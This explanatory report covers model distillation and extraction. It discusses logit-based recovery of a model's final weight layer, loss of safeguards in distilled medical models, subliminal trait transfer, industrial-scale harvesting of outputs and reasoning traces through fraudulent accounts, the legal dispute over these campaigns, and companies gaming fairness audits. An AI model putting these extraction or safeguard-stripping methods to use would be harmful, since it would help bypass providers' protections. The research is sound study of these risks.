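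The same paper describes a second experiment, which fine-tuned a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model on the 10,750 examples that later drew press attention. These were about 5,000 mathematics solutions containing reflection and self-correction, plus Chinese translations. The model was then tested on tasks outside mathematics. Expert ratings on two sets of 50 open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Factual recall was flat on one test (10.6% before and 10.4% after) and fell from 69.1% to 62.7% on another, partly because the copy wrote as if it had used a search engine and made up the results. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. The higher ratings could again be partly due to style, since people were judging long, well-structured answers.

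In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) isolated the effect of the worked steps by training the same 7-billion-parameter student twice on a 14-billion-parameter teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, once with the full answers and once with the reasoning removed. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 with the reasoning and 31.4% without it. The text loss covers only a token or two when the answer is a bare "42", but hundreds when it is a full solution, including the intermediate steps. Some of the drop may instead come from training on bare answers, which also teaches a student to stop showing its work. Scores did not fall on programming problems, where there was little to remove because a program contains its own steps.

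Copiers can also reproduce judgment, the skill the résumé grader needs. Sun and colleagues trained students on the scores that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to other models' answers. Their best student reached 87.0% accuracy at picking the better of two answers, where guessing would get about half right, and 73.3% at giving a score. The method needs few queries because each score can be reused in several comparisons. Scoring ten answers to one question gives the copier 45 pairwise comparisons. These are imperfect, since the original models' scores agreed with their own direct comparisons only about 89% of the time.

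More data does not always help. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, one type of student model stayed about as accurate, another improved slightly, and two got worse. The quality and kind of answers seem to matter more than their number, which is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' success with a few thousand well-targeted questions.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report that describes the Shanghai project, states that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The experiments above are consistent with this, since each copied a limited range of skills and the Shanghai copy stayed behind its teacher. However, *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* notes that a student with the same architecture as its teacher can sometimes outperform it.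 A copier who discards the teacher's wrong answers also trains the student on a more accurate set of answers than the teacher produced. Huang and colleagues' argument that a teacher's ability sets a ceiling for its students therefore does not hold as a general rule.

### Recovering one layer of weights

None of these students contains its teacher's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that outputs can reveal some of them. The attack relies on the last step a language model takes before it produces its logits. By then the model has turned the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

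z = W · h

The vector h is much shorter than the list of logits z. One version of Llama, for example, has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers, so its logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, however varied the prompts are.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this matters. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1):

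| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1 | Logit for prompt 2 | Logit for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "no" | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| "maybe" | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| "never" | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the column for prompt 3 is twice the column for prompt 1 minus the column for prompt 2. The column for every further prompt will also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is 2, which is the length of the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank never exceeds the hidden size, and equals it unless the hidden vectors or W leave some direction unused. In GPT-2 Small, some directions are effectively unused, and the method found a size of 757 instead of 768.

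The columns also reveal W itself, but only up to a change of coordinates. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the logits unchanged, so nobody could distinguish the two versions from their outputs. The same applies to any reversible mixing of the hidden numbers.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits, but Carlini and colleagues showed that they could reconstruct the lists from what the APIs did return. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The models' hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

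The recovered layer is only a small part of a model, so the attack does not produce a working copy. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, where the calculations are no longer simple multiplications, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. Their attack matters mainly because it disproved the assumption that an API reveals nothing exact about the weights behind it.

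Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The restrictions also hinder legitimate users, such as auditors and other researchers, who use some of the same features.

### A guarantee for low-rank models

Rank also appears in a theorem about copying a model's whole behaviour. Liu and Moitra treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of a fixed length T. They cut the sequences at some point and imagine a table with one column for every possible beginning and one row for every possible ending. Each entry is the probability of that ending given that beginning. The model has rank S if the table has at most S linearly independent columns wherever the sequences are cut. S numbers are then enough to summarise everything about the beginning that affects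 what comes next.

The theorem assumes that the copier can submit any beginning and receive a random ending, which is close to what an ordinary text API offers. Under that assumption, an algorithm can learn a close copy with queries and computation that grow only polynomially in the rank S, the vocabulary size, the length T and 1/η, where η is the permitted error. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy and the original will differ by at most η in the probability they give to any set of sequences. If η is 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that no such probability is off by more than one percentage point.

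This result is about fidelity, since the algorithm recovers the model's behavior without finding its weights. It also improves on earlier work that needed an additional condition on the model. But the guarantee is limited in three ways.

First, the rank has to be low. The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves between a limited number of internal states, but nobody has shown that a modern language model has a low rank in this sense. If S is enormous, a polynomial in S is of no practical use. The fixed length is another simplification. Finally, the error of η applies to sequences weighted by how likely the model is to write them from scratch, so a copy could satisfy the theorem and still respond badly to a prompt that the model itself would almost never have written. Real users send many such prompts.

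Later work brings the theory closer to real models. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a similar table from logits instead of probabilities and found that a low-rank table approximates it well for a wide range of public models. The short hidden vector that Carlini and colleagues used does not imply this result, because it limits only the next token, while the table covers longer continuations. The researchers also generated a sensible reply to one prompt by combining a model's logits on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

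In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) then proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property, provided the API returns logits. The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink quickly as the rank d increases, but in the model they measured, it shrank roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving the error would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories. The copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

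### What a copy inherits

A student model learns from the answers the copier collected, so it can inherit a skill, a bias or a safeguard only if those answers contain some trace of it. This is why studies of safeguards seem to disagree.

The copies made by Gudibande and colleagues became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations. Those conversations included refusals of questionable requests, and the copies learned to refuse similarly. In the second Shanghai experiment, which used only mathematics, the share of safe answers fell from 92% to 86.5% on one set of 200 safety questions. On two other sets, it rose slightly or stayed at 100%.

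Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report a much larger loss. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They then sent harmful requests to the copy, to Meditron and to the Llama model as it was before training. An automated classifier labelled the replies:

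| Model | Unsafe replies to 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe replies to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 86% | 65% |
| Meditron (teacher) | 66% | 49% |
| Llama before training | 46% | 48% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers while safeguards collapse. Their evidence is stronger for the loss of safeguards. The copy was less safe than the model it started from in both tests, and the difference in the larger test is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study offers little evidence that the copy was good. On ordinary medical questions, the main similarity score between the copy's answers and Meditron's was 0.42, lower than the 0.50 for the Llama model before fine-tuning. Every student in the study was trained on Meditron's answers, so we also cannot tell whether copying a model weakens safeguards more than other fine-tuning on harmless medical text would.

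The safety measurements also conflict. By the paper's count, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the handwritten requests, yet the classifier labelled 66% of its replies unsafe, so at least 52% of its replies were counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either Meditron was a poor example of safe behaviour, or the classifier was too strict, or both.

The safety labels suggest that the copy may have learned some of its teacher's failings. Of the 50 requests, the copy gave unsafe replies to 43 and Meditron to 33. The two models received the same label, safe or unsafe, on 40 requests, which is the highest agreement possible with those totals. The copy was therefore unsafe on every request where Meditron was, and on ten more.

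There is less direct evidence about biases. Gudibande and colleagues state that copies inherit the original's biases, but did not measure this. A résumé grader trained on a teacher's grades could learn to mark down certain names if the training prompts included enough of them. If the prompts contained no names, the grader would have no examples of the bias to learn from, and its treatment of names would probably depend more on its own base model.

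Even a high-fidelity copy may not have the same bias as the original. Suppose a copy agrees with the original on 95% of yes-or-no decisions for each of two groups. Each group's acceptance rate could differ from the original's by up to 5 percentage points, and the gap between the groups could differ by up to 10. GPT-3.5-turbo has a 2.12-point gap in favour of white names, so a copy with this level of agreement could favour either group.

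A trait can also pass through answers that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Models with the same base start from the same weights, so training the second to match the first's outputs on almost any subject tends to move its weights in the direction the first model's had moved.

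This kind of hidden transfer is therefore mainly a concern for companies that distil their own models, and for anyone who fine-tunes a public model on the outputs of another version of it. When an outsider trains an Alibaba model on OpenAI's answers, the two models have different bases, so the Alibaba model should learn mostly what the answers visibly contain.

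## The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026 and the dispute over them

Researchers have trained useful student models on a few thousand well-chosen answers. US companies and officials say that Chinese developers have collected many millions of answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through false accounts. There is fairly strong evidence that these developers sent the queries, but much less about how much the answers improved their models. People also disagree about whether to call the practice theft.

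### The accusations

The dispute began with R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with public weights in January 2025. R1 seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

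In February 2026 three companies made further disclosures, which Just Security summarises. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and found ways around its access restrictions. Google's threat intelligence group said similar attempts on Gemini had increased over the previous year. Anthropic gave the most detail, attributing over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

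On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He wrote that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also questioned whether such models would be reliable and promised to share intelligence with US companies. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

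On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their development work. It also says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present this awareness as an inference, without direct evidence.

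Anthropic published new figures the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table combines them with Anthropic's February figures. Many of the target skills are "agentic", meaning that the model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level programming, long tasks |
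| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million (February report); over 23 million, May to July 2026 | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million (February report) | Agentic coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 (February report); over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 | Reasoning, grading, cybersecurity (mainly from another US company's model) |
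| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 | Coding sessions, grading |
| SenseTime | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors | Not stated |
| StepFun | No count; accused by the US agencies only | Coding, agentic tasks |

The September figure for Alibaba is higher than an earlier count and averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over two weeks in July.

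These numbers count uses of Claude rather than training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to help build its internal research software.

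### What the providers saw and what they inferred

A provider can see how many requests arrive, what they contain, which accounts send them and when, but it has to infer who is behind the accounts. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February report with "high confidence". Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers there. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

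Anthropic's evidence is fairly strong because several kinds of clue point to the same companies. But Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it supports. OpenAI's and Google's disclosures add some independent support. The government advisory is only partly independent, because it repeats some of what Anthropic had already reported, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch.

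Some campaigns also obtained reasoning traces that were meant to stay hidden. Anthropic reports that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu collected Claude's reasoning for use in training. This makes the campaigns more serious, because in Jiang's experiment the student model learned far more mathematics from worked steps than from answers alone.

A provider knows much less about how its answers are used after they leave its servers. Anthropic states as fact that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It is more cautious about Zhipu, which "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training, and about Xiaomi, which "may have" offered a free trial of one of its models to collect conversations for distillation. None of these statements includes a measure of how much a model improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant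 gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but those experiments show only what a copier could achieve and do not establish how much Alibaba's models gained.

The advisory is less reliable on some details. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that DeepSeek used twelve American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period ended and months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates for the campaign are wrong.

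The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Anthropic says that Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but the public evidence is not enough to tell whether Kimi K3 was trained on data from Fable.

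### How much distillation explains

In a report carried by AsiaOne on November 17, 2026, Reuters found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to train a smaller model to write such plans.

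A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Teams with few chips can reuse difficult answers in training. Poor domestic data may be another reason. According to the newsletter Interconnected, researchers at one Chinese lab had tried local data vendors and found their material a waste of time.

The documents show that the practice is common, but they cannot show how much it contributed to any leading model. Many describe small models built for a particular job, and companies have little reason to publish the details of their best models. A US official familiar with talks between the two governments told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several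 factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, estimated the effect of the February campaigns. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, contained about 20 billion. Lambert concluded that the two companies had enough data to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

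The September figures change this assessment. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although much of that would be unusable or unrelated to training. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February figure. That weakens an argument Bahrad Sokhansanj made earlier in September in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). Sokhansanj observed that DeepSeek had some of the strongest models in China despite having used Claude far less than its rivals, which suggested that distillation mattered little. The argument may still hold for DeepSeek's older models, unless the company was using other American models heavily at the time.

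Lambert also objected that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Teachers' outputs also sometimes make a student worse, and finding out which ones help is a research problem. Lambert therefore doubted that distillation was crucial even to the later stages of training, where it helps most.

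This objection limits how much distillation can explain but does not rule it out as a partial explanation. A teacher model can write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to score training data and write tasks, and that Xiaomi used it to judge answers and reconstruct coding environments. The student model still needs chips for its own practice. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If answers from American models were a good substitute for chips, Moonshot would have less reason to expect such a delay.

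China's Ministry of Commerce argues that distillation cannot account for Chinese models, because the interval between US and Chinese releases is extremely short and some Chinese models already lead the world. The short interval is weak evidence, since a developer can train its own base model in advance and fine-tune it on a new teacher's answers in the final weeks. MiniMax allegedly began collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release. Examples of Chinese models surpassing American ones would be stronger evidence, though a distilled model can still beat its teacher on some tasks.

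The public evidence fits the view that distillation helped several Chinese developers catch up faster, mainly in skills such as coding and tool use, where a good teacher model was available. It does not support the stronger claim that distillation is the main reason for their progress. To test that claim, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies can do that.

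### The argument that this is theft

Those who call these campaigns theft rely on four premises:

1. A model's outputs embody costly work.
2. The provider's terms forbid using them to train a competing model.
3. The copiers obtained access by fraud.
4. The copy harms the provider or the public.

US developers spend billions on computing power and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. Just Security argues that when Chinese companies extract the skills of the resulting models and give them away in open models, they are in effect making US developers subsidise the world's AI market.

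The cost of making something does not give its maker a right over everything others learn from it. Distillation is also standard practice. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". A common practice can still be wrong, but if learning from a rival's outputs is theft, xAI is also guilty of it, and few of those who accuse DeepSeek have said so.

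OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A company that ignores these terms breaks a contract, which people do not normally call theft. Sokhansanj argues that if every violation of a website's terms counted as theft, the word would have no clear limit. The providers have also enforced their terms selectively. According to Lambert, academics and small developers worried for years about breaking these terms, but no provider took action against them.

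The premise about fraud is the strongest. Anthropic alleges that the services supplying access to Chinese developers used false identities, stolen credit cards and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anyone who uses a stolen card or key has stolen from its owner, and it is no defence that other companies also distil. However, this premise concerns only fraud in getting access, so it would hold whatever the users asked Claude. It also does not cover SenseTime, which allegedly bought its transcripts from vendors. That may have violated the privacy of the people whose conversations they were, but it is not the same as opening false accounts.

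The alleged harms are lost business for the provider and, for the public, the spread of dangerous skills without safeguards. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. It also says that in its own research, such models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers they were trained on contained little about those subjects. Public experiments on whether safeguards transfer have had mixed results, depending partly on whether the training answers included refusals.

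Military use is better documented. Reuters earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes proposals in the Chinese literature to use distilled models in surveillance and cyber operations.

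Sokhansanj replies that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to these dangers, since existing open-weight models might give the same help. He wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study the question before Congress restricts the practice. The harm to the public also doesn't depend on theft. If a Chinese company built an equally capable model by itself, with no safeguards, that model would be just as dangerous.

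Critics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy. American developers trained their models on internet text, often without permission and possibly in breach of websites' terms, and they face copyright lawsuits over it. After Anthropic's February report, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The privacy group EPIC contrasted US developers' scraping with their complaints about DeepSeek, but accepted that concerns about theft of US companies' intellectual property are legitimate. The Chinese ministry says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models.

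Just Security answers that the cases differ because US courts can hold American developers liable for copyright infringement, while the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade access restrictions and work in a country where commercial AI can pass to the military. It adds that the US government has a national security interest in stopping the campaigns even if American companies have behaved badly. The ministry's comparison is also weak where a Chinese developer has published a model's weights under a licence that lets others build on them, because the US company then has permission.

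These replies are better arguments for government action than for calling distillation "theft". A developer that trained on other people's writing without asking cannot easily claim that training on someone's words without permission is always theft, because much of what US developers have done would then be theft too. It can still object to false identities and stolen keys as fraud without being hypocritical.

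### The legal position

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Sokhansanj reviews the intellectual property rights it might infringe and finds that most do not apply. Copyright could protect a model's software, but distillation does not copy it. Copyright protects the model's answers only if a human author contributed enough to them, and even then the rights would not automatically belong to the provider. Patents also offer little protection, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers without using any patented method.

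The arguments are most evenly balanced under trade secret law. It protects valuable information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a possible precedent, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that were individually public. That case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code, so Sokhansanj doubted that it would extend to distillation.

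In July Sokhansanj wrote that the legal position would be different if copiers had obtained full hidden reasoning traces, but that there was no evidence they had. Two months later Anthropic alleged in detail that copiers had obtained such traces. A trade secret claim over the traces now looks more plausible than one over ordinary answers, though a provider would still have to persuade a court that reasoning produced in response to a customer's query is the provider's secret.

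The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may be more useful. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so misusing information one is allowed to see generally doesn't violate it. Breaking a provider's terms is therefore unlikely to violate the Act on its own. A copier who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might violate it, because they are getting past a barrier. The Act would be hard to enforce even in a strong case, since the people involved are mostly in China.

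The case against former Google engineer Linwei Ding and the sanctions that followed concern trade secrets taken by an insider, not distillation. Prosecutors accused Ding of taking confidential AI files from Google while secretly working with two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The judge later threw out the counts of economic espionage, and Ding received a one-year prison sentence. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him, according to an Associated Press report, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

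### Beijing's answer and the threat of sanctions

None of the six companies named in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

The government had given a fuller answer on July 27, after senior US officials responded to Kimi K3's release by threatening investigations and sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and applied a double standard. It noted that nearly 200 US startups had urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and it threatened to take "all measures necessary" in response to sanctions. It did not address the accounts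 and traffic that Anthropic had described. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that portraying distillation as theft helps the US government justify further export controls and extend its domestic policy abroad.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. US officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. The policy documents that Reuters reviewed encourage Chinese companies to use distillation, particularly in manufacturing, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

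The US government has threatened more penalties for distillation than it has imposed. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not listed any company over distillation.

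Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages. The US government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then create a sanctions programme for the individuals and account resellers involved, and cut the companies off from the US financial system only if they continued. Each stage would have conditions for lifting it. The main risk is retaliation, since China could restrict exports of the rare earths that US manufacturers need.

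Zhipu's record suggests that the first stage might achieve little by itself. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic accuses it of running a distillation campaign in the summer of 2026. The list restricts exports of goods such as chips but does not stop a company from sending prompts through someone else's account.

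In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that further restricts Chinese companies' access to chips. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, the rule and US developers' crackdown on distillation together leave Chinese developers facing a "dire future".

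## Whether measuring bias requires learning the model

If measuring the gap between two groups required learning most of a model's decisions, every thorough audit would also produce a copy of the model, and providers would have a good reason to refuse audits.

An auditor with a close enough copy of a model can always use it to estimate the model's demographic parity gap. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that if the copy disagrees with the original on a share α of applicants, and the smaller group makes up a share p of them, the two models' gaps differ by at most α/p. If the models agree on 99% of applicants and the smaller group makes up 20%, the copy's gap is off by at most 5 percentage points. It is harder to say whether an auditor can measure the gap with less than a copy.

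### Sampling at random

Suppose a model accepts or rejects job applications, and an auditor has a large pool of applications and knows each applicant's group. The auditor queries the model about randomly chosen applicants from both groups and subtracts one group's acceptance rate from the other's. Getting within ε of the true gap takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. In the worst case, where the model accepts half of each group, about 770 queries per group give a 95% chance of being within 5 percentage points. Getting within 1 point takes about 19,200 per group.

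These numbers are the same however complicated the model is, whether it is a rule with one threshold or a language model. The auditor ends up with 1,540 applications and the model's yes-or-no answers to them, which a copier could use as training data. That would be plenty for copying a simple rule. The copier would learn very little from them about a model that weighs thousands of features of a text, although they are enough to estimate the gap.

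An auditor can measure the bias of some simple models with fewer queries by copying them than by sampling at random. A linear classifier multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total is above a threshold. For certain populations, an auditor who chooses queries carefully can learn such a model to within ε using about d × log(1/ε) queries. With ten features and an ε of 0.01, that is about 46 queries, against 10,000 for random sampling, leaving constant factors aside. Yan and Zhang prove that when the two groups' features follow bell curves, no method can use many fewer queries than whichever of these two needs fewer.

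### A guarantee that outlasts the audit

A random sample describes only the model that answered the queries. The company may change its model after the audit, perhaps to undo whatever made the audit go well. Yan and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming a test. They assume that the company can switch to any other model of the same kind that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could expose any other switch by sending those queries again.

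Let H be the set of models the company might be using, such as all linear classifiers, and let h* be the one it actually uses. After the auditor has queried a set of applicants S, the models still consistent with the answers are

V(S) = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}

A manipulation-proof audit is one whose estimate m holds for every model in this set:

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every h in V(S)

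Here μ(h) is the parity gap of model h. The condition holds when the largest and smallest parity gaps among the models in V(S) differ by at most 2ε and the auditor reports the midpoint.

A random audit can be accurate and still fail this test badly. In Yan and Zhang's example, one group has 2/ε² applicants, and the company's possible models cover every combination of answers for that group. All of these models reject everyone in the other group. The auditor queries a random half of the first group, which is 400 of 800 applicants if ε is 0.05. Suppose the company's current model rejects all 800. The auditor correctly reports a gap of zero. The company can then switch to a model that accepts the 400 applicants the auditor didn't query. The new model matches every answer the auditor recorded, but the gap is now 50 points.

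Protecting an audit against manipulation can require many more queries. If the first group had a million applicants, about two dozen random queries would give a 90% chance of estimating the gap to within 25 points. A manipulation-proof audit with the same margin could take half a million queries.

### Sixteen applicants and an unknown pass mark

The auditor can do much better when H is small. Yan and Zhang describe the best fixed strategy as a game. At each step, the auditor asks about the applicant for whom the less helpful answer leaves the fewest further questions, and stops once the gaps still possible span no more than 2ε. This strategy is intractable to compute in general, but a small case can be worked by hand.

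Sixteen applicants, eight from each of two groups, all have different test scores. The model accepts everyone at or above a pass mark that the auditor does not know. It may accept any number of applicants from 0 to 16, so there are 17 possible models. The auditor wants to estimate the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates to within 1/16, so it can stop once the remaining possible values of the gap span 1/8 or less.

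The number of queries depends on where the groups fall on the scale:

| Applicants accepted | Gap if the groups alternate along the scale | Gap if one group holds the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4/8 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 4/8 |
| 15 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If the groups alternate, the gap is either 0 or 1/8 wherever the pass mark lies. The auditor can therefore measure the bias to within 1/16 by reporting 1/16, without querying the model or learning anything about it. A copier who wants the pass mark itself must find it among 17 possibilities, which takes up to five yes-or-no answers.

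If one group holds the upper half of the scale and the other the lower half, the gap rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the pass mark drops. The auditor now needs up to four queries. Suppose the model accepts the top 14. The auditor asks about the 8th-highest applicant (accepted), the 12th (accepted), the 14th (accepted) and the 16th (rejected). The model must accept either 14 or 15 people, so the gap is 2/8 or 1/8, and the auditor reports 3/16. The auditor also has a nearly perfect copy of the model, because the four answers reveal its decision on every applicant except the 15th.

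Both cases have the same model and required accuracy, but they differ in how strongly the gap depends on the auditor's uncertainty about the model. Real applicant pools fall between these extremes.

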